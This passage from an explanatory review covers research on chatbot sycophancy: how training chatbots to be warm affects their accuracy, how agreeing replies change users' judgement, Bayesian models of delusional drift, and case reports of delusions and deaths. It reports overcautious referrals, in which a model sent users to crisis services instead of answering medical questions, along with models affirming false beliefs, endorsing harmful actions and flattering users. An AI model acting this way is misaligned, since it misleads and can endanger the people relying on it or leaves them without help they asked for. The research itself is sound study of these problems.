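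These results exclude the 30% of participants who failed criteria set in advance, for instance by making too many errors on the letter task. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but hardly larger (d = 0.08). Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the project did not settle whether ego depletion exists. Still, an effect this hard to detect is unlikely to explain much of why people trust chatbots in the evening.

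The failed replications count against the claim that a short bout of self-control noticeably weakens the next one. They also weaken one proposed explanation for the findings on lost sleep, that sleep loss exhausts people's self-control and so makes them easier to influence. They don't refute the findings themselves, because losing sleep is a much stronger treatment. Häusser's sleepless participants rated their mental fatigue at 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.73 for the rested group.

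Long mental work could still make people less willing to check advice, since a brief laboratory task doesn't reproduce the fatigue of a ten-hour shift. Vohs and colleagues found signs of a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but only in an exploratory analysis that needs to be confirmed with new data. The sleep experiments also warrant some caution because they are small, and small studies once made ego depletion look much stronger than it was.

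### Chatbot use at night

Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis of how the topics people discuss with a chatbot vary by hour and date. Its data are 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts, which automated classifiers sorted into 30 topics. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings from late at night until dawn. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour of the day. Conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day.

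These rankings don't show how many conversations took place. Suppose people have 200 conversations about work and 100 about philosophy in one afternoon hour, then 20 about work and 50 about philosophy in one hour at night. Philosophy now ranks above work, but people are discussing it half as often as they did in the afternoon. The analysis also can't show when people look for comfort, because its "advice" category combines emotional support with feedback and brainstorming on almost anything.

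Interviews give a more personal picture but can't show how common this reliance is. The people Garofalo and Vecchione spoke to mentioned insomnia and late nights in general. Some would rather have talked to a friend or a mental health professional but felt they had access to neither.

Neither source measured tiredness, and using a chatbot late at night does not show that someone is tired. A night-shift nurse using one at three in the morning may have slept all afternoon, and someone else may be exhausted by six in the evening. Night also means that friends are asleep and there is less to distract people from a worry. Even if researchers found that users trusted chatbots more at night, they would still have to separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of being alone.

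### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have made people tired and then measured how much they trust a chatbot. Researchers could adapt Häusser's design to do so, randomly assigning people to a week of normal sleep or a week with five hours in bed each night, which is closer to ordinary life than a night with no sleep. A third group could sleep normally and then do several hours of demanding mental work.

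The questions should be personal but have answers the researchers can check, so they could recruit pairs of friends. One friend would rate from 0 to 100 how upset they would be if the other cancelled a dinner at short notice. The other would guess the number, read a reply suggesting an answer, and guess again. Some suggestions would be close to the true number and others far from it. The researchers would vary whether the reply was warm or plain, and whether participants believed that a chatbot or a person had written it.

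If tired participants gave more weight to all the suggestions, fatigue would probably increase advice-taking in general, as it did with flight distances. If they gave more weight only to the chatbot's suggestions, or only to the warm ones, fatigue would be changing how people respond to that kind of advice. Their final errors would show whether the extra reliance helped or harmed them. The researchers could also offer a second opinion before the final guess and record who asked for it. They should measure loneliness too, to avoid mistaking its effects for those of fatigue.

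The study would need to be much larger than Häusser's. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one for the good adviser (d = 0.32). Five hours in bed may well have a weaker effect than a night without sleep, in which case they would need even more people.

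## What happens to accuracy when a chatbot is trained to be warm

Loneliness and fatigue may change how the student judges a chatbot's answer. If she also writes that she is miserable, the answer itself may get worse, particularly if developers have trained the chatbot to be warm. The main evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford retrained five language models to write more warmly. The models then made more factual mistakes, most of all when users sounded sad. A critique from October 2026 agrees that such retraining does damage, but argues that warmth is not the main cause.

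### How the researchers made the models warmer

The Oxford team selected 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, spread evenly over several kinds of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in the style of a close and supportive friend. The team told it to add empathy, reassurance and words like "we", and to leave the facts unchanged. As a check, they compared 50 of the new replies with the originals.

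They used the rewritten conversations to retrain GPT-4o itself and four models that anyone can download: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The method, supervised fine-tuning, makes a model more likely to produce replies like the examples. To measure warmth, the team used an old model, GPT-2, to calculate whether each reply was more likely to follow a phrase like "My friend said" than one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

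The original and warm models then answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common falsehoods, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The medical questions came from exams, and the team reworded them to sound more like a user's, changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother, a 15-year-old", for example. GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. On a sample of answers, it agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

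### More errors, especially for sad users

Warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy claims and 4.9 for trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

The researchers also added remarks to the same questions, for example about the user's mood or what the user thought the answer was. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models' on the same messages.

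| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| An emotion (happiness, anger or sadness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The 12.1 figure is a simple average without the statistical adjustment, and the matching figure for the question alone is 6.8. Sadness accounts for most of emotion's effect, since the gaps for happiness and anger did not differ significantly from the gap for the question alone.

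In the paper's best-known example, a user writes that they are feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and says they think it is. The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model says it is sorry the user feels that way and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

The team could add the sad remark and the false belief to a question separately or together, so they could test each with and without the other. They could also distinguish sycophancy from ignorance by comparing a model's answers with and without the false belief. Errors the model makes in both cases cancel out, so measured sycophancy rises only when the model answers correctly on its own but wrongly after the user suggests a wrong answer.

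The user's sadness has nothing to do with the shape of the Earth, and the warm model could have offered the same sympathy before giving the right answer. Few people would believe this mistake, but some others were subtler. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes a warm model that, when asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, replied that there were "lots of differing opinions", although the user had expressed no doubts. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary page for the study (2026) gives another example. Asked about the hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack, a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

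### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

The increase in errors varied widely between models, as a breakdown in the preprint shows (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). This is why the paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, although the average is 7.43. The figures below are increases in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions.

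| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

With the other remarks included, the gap reached 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and message, so the headline range describes the worse cases. Most of those cases involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time, had gaps of about 2 to 8 points, and sadness alone did not widen its gap.

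The Oxford press release added to the confusion by reporting percentage points as percentages, in the phrase "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.43%, for example, that is an increase of 7.43 points but 37% more mistakes. The press release therefore understates the relative increase, which averaged about 60% across the four sets of questions. The study's other headline figure, that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, is also a relative increase.

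### Testing other explanations

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. So the damage seems to have been selective, at least in the larger models.

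The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But each 100 characters changed the error rate by only 0.32 points, so the 143-character difference would explain less than half a point. With length taken into account, warmth still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

For the most important check, the team retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The changes ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. If the conversations or the training process had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have made them too. The team acknowledges that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. Concise, factual replies also suit quiz questions, so cold training could have offset some damage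 from the conversations themselves.

Finally, the team instructed three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. This had smaller and less consistent effects. In the preprint, the instruction made Qwen-32B about 4 points less accurate on plain questions and about 10 points less accurate when the user was sad and mistaken. It made Llama-70B about 4 points more accurate on plain questions, but almost 4 points less accurate when the user was sad and mistaken. The instruction therefore reduced Llama-70B's accuracy only in some conversations, mainly when a correct answer meant contradicting someone who was upset.

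### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the connection from people. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to spare someone's feelings or avoid a quarrel, particularly when a friend is struggling. Warm language may therefore often appear alongside agreement in the text that models learn from. Training a model to be warmer could then also make it agree more often, even if none of the training examples contains a false statement. Human raters may strengthen the connection if they reward kind replies over correct ones.

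This explains why the gap grew when users were sad or stated a false belief. It explains less well why warm models also did worse on plain trivia, where there was no user belief to contradict. One of the preprint's examples looks more like confusion than tact. The warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without American involvement, then mentioned that the United States had played a significant role in it.

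Research on the inner workings of a newer model partly supports this idea. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each. The "loving" pattern was active just before the model replied to all 12 emotional messages they tried, including ones about a dog's death and a colleague taking credit for the user's work. Suppressing positive emotion patterns made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. These results don't show that the model feels anything, as Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out.

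### The case against blaming warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested how retraining a model on conversations with their original replies affects it, which the Oxford team had not done. They retrained three small models, with about 8 billion parameters each, on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of collection as the Oxford team's. One version of the training data kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by subject. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, on three tests that the Oxford team also used.

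| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think this is because long, varied conversations are unlike the single factual questions in the tests, and a model that adapts to one kind of text can get worse at another.

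This seriously challenges the claim that warmth caused the whole 7.43-point increase. But it is hard to reconcile with the Oxford team's cold models, which were trained on similar conversations and lost little or no accuracy. Model size may partly explain the difference, since the cold models were all much larger, and Llama-8B was the only Oxford model whose general knowledge clearly suffered. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, which could have done more damage. But their explanation doesn't account for why a sad remark before the question widened the gap by more than 4 points. That should not have happened if the conversations had simply made models worse at quizzes.

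A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth itself can make models less honest. They trained models on 4,803 examples that closely resembled the test questions, and for each one GPT-4o wrote both a warm reply and a reply in a tone suited to the subject. This time, warm training left trivia and maths scores almost unchanged. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three warm models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the tone suited to the subject, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. The user messages were identical, so the style of the replies probably explains much of the difference, though their content may have differed too.

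Shi and colleagues also tested how users' emotions affect the models by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark to 1,664 questions. They tried this on six versions of the chatbots: two of the models, each in its original form and after both kinds of retraining. Trivia scores never improved and fell by up to 5 points. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. The original Llama-8B dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions. But honesty improved in all six versions, and the models agreed with users slightly less often.

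### From retrained models to real chatbots

All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The study's method was also simpler than a large company's training, which has many stages and can reward accuracy along with warmth. Developers of small companion apps are more likely to use something like the Oxford method.

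OpenAI's experience suggests that the effect of making a chatbot warmer depends on how the company does it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company withdrew a 2025 update meant to improve the model's personality because the result was "overly flattering or agreeable". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reports that later that year OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement gave no figures, and OpenAI itself called the changes subtle, so this is only weak evidence that a chatbot can be made warmer without becoming more sycophantic.

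No users took part in the Oxford study, so it can't show whether anyone would have believed the extra errors. The models answered single messages, and the sad remarks came from a list of only five. People may seldom mention their sadness when asking a trivia question, but they often do when asking for personal advice, where answers can't be checked against a key. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving such advice, which is closer to the student's situation.

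### Attempts to keep both

The simplest remedy is a more careful instruction. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided this loss and hardly affected its maths. But even with the best instruction they tried, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time, and Llama-8B 77%.

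Their training with varied tones used direct replies for maths, logic and law, firm ones where users wanted agreement, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support. This raised the share of questions on which Llama-8B resisted sycophancy from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it was still sycophantic more than 90% of the time. Varying the tone also reduced empathy somewhat, since training on warm replies alone produced the most empathetic model in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sorting by subject is also crude, because the student's message would count as emotional support and get a warm reply even though it contains a belief that someone should question.

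Another approach is to change a model's internal activity while it writes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* offers some hope for this. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise correspond to different patterns inside models, and that researchers can adjust each one separately. Warmth may be harder to separate from sycophancy. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked mostly with Llama 2, a model from 2023. In the standard method, researchers average the model's internal activity over sycophantic answers and subtract the average over other answers. The result is a direction, u, and they can then shift the activity x along it:

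x′ = x + αu

A negative α makes the model less sycophantic but also less warm, because the directions for the two traits overlap. It cut the model's sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 and its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth back in the ordinary way raised the warmth score only to 30.0. Ogasawara and colleagues then transformed the activity so that each trait had its own independent axis, which brought warmth up to about 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. This was a clear improvement, but the model was still much less warm than it was originally.

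Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether this would keep the models both warm and accurate. In such a reply, a chatbot might tell the student that the silence must hurt, but that she can't know from three unanswered messages why her friend has gone quiet.

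## How a chatbot's agreement changes users' judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who received agreeing replies from a chatbot about a conflict were surer that they were in the right, and less willing to make up with the other person, than those who received critical replies. A warm writing style made no detectable difference to how sure they were or how willing they were to make up.

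### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured social sycophancy, which can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the statement but still affirms the person.

The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, three kinds of message: 3,027 requests for advice; 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document; and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. People use the forum to ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and its voters had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. The researchers then calculated the share of replies endorsing the user's action, among those that took a clear position.

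The models endorsed the forum posters' behaviour in 51% of cases and the harmful actions in 47%. For the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper puts the models' rate 48% higher. Overall, it reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because 51, 47 and 48 average 48.7, and a relative increase can't be calculated from the forum's human rate of zero. If the 48% is also in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, more than twice the human rate.

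Users may not notice this approval because it often sounds like neutral analysis. Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The reply never stated that the user was right, but it began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand".

### Three experiments on conflicts

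In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on posts from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. One version of the chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not.

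Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after agreement than after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, writing style varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
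| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The differences in points are more informative than the percentages, because the percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, the 62% would become about 89%. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about what had happened to them. But a difference of one point is still large for a single short conversation.

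The participants' messages come closest to a measure of behaviour. In them, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Agreeing replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. In the student's case, such a reply might focus on how much she had put into the friendship and never mention that her friend could be ill or busy.

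People rated the agreeing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

### Agreement matters more than warmth

The experiment with 804 people tested agreement and warmth separately. Participants read a reply that was either agreeing or critical, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not make agreement more persuasive.

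The experiment with 801 people used only the neutral style but varied whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or another person. They trusted it less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but agreement shifted their judgement of the conflict just as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that a stronger warning, that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, also lowered trust without reliably changing judgement.

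A businesslike chatbot can mislead people as much as a friendly one if it agrees with them as often. Warmth could still matter indirectly, because training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. A user might then blame the chatbot's affectionate tone for a mistake that came from its agreement.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect of warmth, because splitting 804 people into four groups leaves only about 200 in each. Participants also read a single reply about an imagined conflict, so it can't show what happens when someone who is lonely receives warm replies every night for months.

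Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The stronger effect makes sense, because approval from an impartial judge would be better evidence than approval from a loyal friend. However, the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not vary it, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

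### What the comparison with criticism leaves open

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison AI had instructions to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Agreement may therefore have made people surer of themselves, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. In the live chats, the average rating for being in the right was roughly 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after agreement. If people would have averaged 5 without a chatbot, criticism caused most of that difference.

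*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one, whose replies went through a second step to remove approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeing AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. In a three-week study, people who talked to the agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one.

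These results suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, but agreement may still have an effect by itself. In another experiment, with 391 people, participants felt that the agreeing AI gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do than the neutral one did (d = 0.39). Nobody has repeated Cheng's exact questions, about being right and making amends, in a study where participants accepted the neutral AI as neutral.

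Cheng and colleagues also measured participants' intentions straight after a conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. The participants were all in the United States, and norms about apologies and blame differ between cultures.

In the published comment *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that chatbots' agreement affected people's intentions but questions the comparison with humans. Meng, as quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), points out that people flatter one another too, and that online commenters may not represent ordinary social life. A friend hearing about a quarrel might side with the speaker far more often than strangers on Reddit would. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic.

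In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is perfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider all at once. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a chatbot to be impartial, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They leave open whether close friends would agree with a user more or less often than a chatbot does. If friends agree as often, a chatbot may be no worse than a friend for someone who wants support, but it would still be a poor substitute for an outside opinion.

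### How repeated agreement can mislead a reasonable person

Suppose the student starts with even odds that her friend has dropped her. On three nights she tells the chatbot that she thinks so, and each time it agrees. She assumes that it is three times as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × P(agrees | she is right) / P(agrees | she is wrong).

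Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, then 9:1, then 27:1. In percentages, her confidence rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and finally 96%.

If the chatbot agrees with whatever she suggests, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1 instead of 3. Her odds should have stayed at 1:1, because its agreement gave her no evidence. Her arithmetic was correct, but she overestimated how selective the chatbot was. Even a ratio of 3 wouldn't justify 96% if the chatbot was only repeating its first assessment of the same story. She would then have only one piece of evidence and should stop at 75%.

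Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out a more general version. A user forms a hypothesis, h*, from some initial evidence, d₀. A sycophantic chatbot then offers an example, d₁, that it has chosen to fit h*, while the user assumes that the example comes from the world at large. Averaged over many such users and examples, the belief in any hypothesis h does not move:

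E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, but as the examples accumulate, each one becomes more confident in the guess they happened to start with.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over the next two rounds, an AI based on GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences, and they could revise their guess. The table shows four of the five versions of the AI.

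| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the puzzle, people try to work out the rule behind a number sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel encouraged, although the sequence fits both their guess and the real rule. A chatbot can therefore mislead people without giving false examples. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses. Nothing depended on solving this abstract puzzle, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

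*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds the feedback in a long conversation. Its simulated user is unsure about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and in each round states an opinion that reflects her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial round, it reports one at random. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever would most support her stated opinion, and may invent it. She updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming the chatbot is impartial, and her new belief influences the opinion she states next.

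Each piece of evidence changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If she sees twelve more pieces for the false view than against it, she goes from even odds to more than 99% confidence in it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became this confident in the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all of them were, it happened in half of the conversations, because the opinion the user stated first determined which view she became confident in.

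Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so the chance that at least one of two pieces does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A chatbot that chooses which facts to report can therefore usually find a true one that supports a false opinion. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still became certain of the false view more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, they noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the chatbot.

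The model shows that even a sensible, careful user can drift into a false belief. It can't show how often this happens to real users, because the simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot, whereas a real user can look something up and the student can ring her friend.

### Overconfidence and changes of opinion

Political conversations provide some evidence of this drift in real people. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief chats with an agreeing chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chats with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The agreeing chatbot also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

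The agreeing chatbot's one-sided facts changed people's views, while its validation of them made the chat enjoyable. This fits Cheng's finding that a reply's content affects judgement more than its tone does.

A smaller study found less influence on opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, though with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a modest difference. People who talked to a version instructed to put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary model, and they found their chatbot less respectful and less trustworthy. Yet in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was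 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that agreement pushes people to extremes. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, some then chatted with an ordinary AI, some chatted with a more sycophantic one, and the rest used no AI.

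The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that AI would push such people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no AI.

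Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect chatbots to agree with them and allow for it, while learning from the facts and counterarguments they receive. In the student's example, this would mean treating the chatbot's agreement as a ratio close to 1 and paying attention only to new information. The ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with correct answers.

The difference between these investment decisions and a quarrel with a friend probably matters. An AI can have a lot of information about investing, which can outweigh its bias, but it has little to offer about the student's friend besides agreement.

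People seem to like roughly the amount of agreement chatbots already give them and to dislike losing it, which would reconcile studies that at first appear to conflict. Cheng's participants preferred agreement to criticism. But Conlon and Schwardmann's found an extra-sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary model.

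Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The same ability to find arguments can reinforce a belief when the chatbot agrees with the user. A chatbot can cite public evidence against a conspiracy theory, but it has no similar evidence about why a user's friend has stopped getting in touch.

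### Whether people follow personal advice and benefit from it

People often act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its advice about hobbies.

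Participants were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice, and participants were about as likely to follow more consequential advice as trivial advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An overall measure of sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had flattered them were more likely to follow its advice, but the researchers had not varied flattery, so it may not have been the cause.

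The advice brought no lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice reported better wellbeing, but this was equally true in both groups, so they may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

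These findings all rely on people's own reports of what they did. The results may also be more favourable than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, though these made up only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. And one conversation in a study is very different from asking a chatbot for advice every night.

The advice itself can be good. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts ranked AI advice above the most popular advice on Reddit overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, so even experts can prefer the more flattering model.

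In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. That protects users only when the reasons given for bad advice are noticeably bad, and in the quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues they often weren't.

### Reports of delusions and suicide

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. According to press reports summarised by Chandra and colleagues, he had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. By late 2025 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. Press reports linked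 serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

When transcripts survive, cases like these can show what a chatbot wrote and how a belief developed alongside its replies. They are good evidence that a chatbot can endorse a delusion or fail someone in danger, and a company doesn't need to know how common that is before trying to prevent it. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbot was flattering them, but kept talking to it. They resemble the simulated users who knew about sycophancy but still became certain of something false.

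Case reports can't show whether the person would have become ill or died without the chatbot. Someone already developing psychosis may use a chatbot more because of it, and a suicidal person may confide in whatever is available. A lawsuit presents one side's account, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The chatbot's agreement is only one possible factor, alongside lost sleep, drug use, isolation and many hours of conversation.

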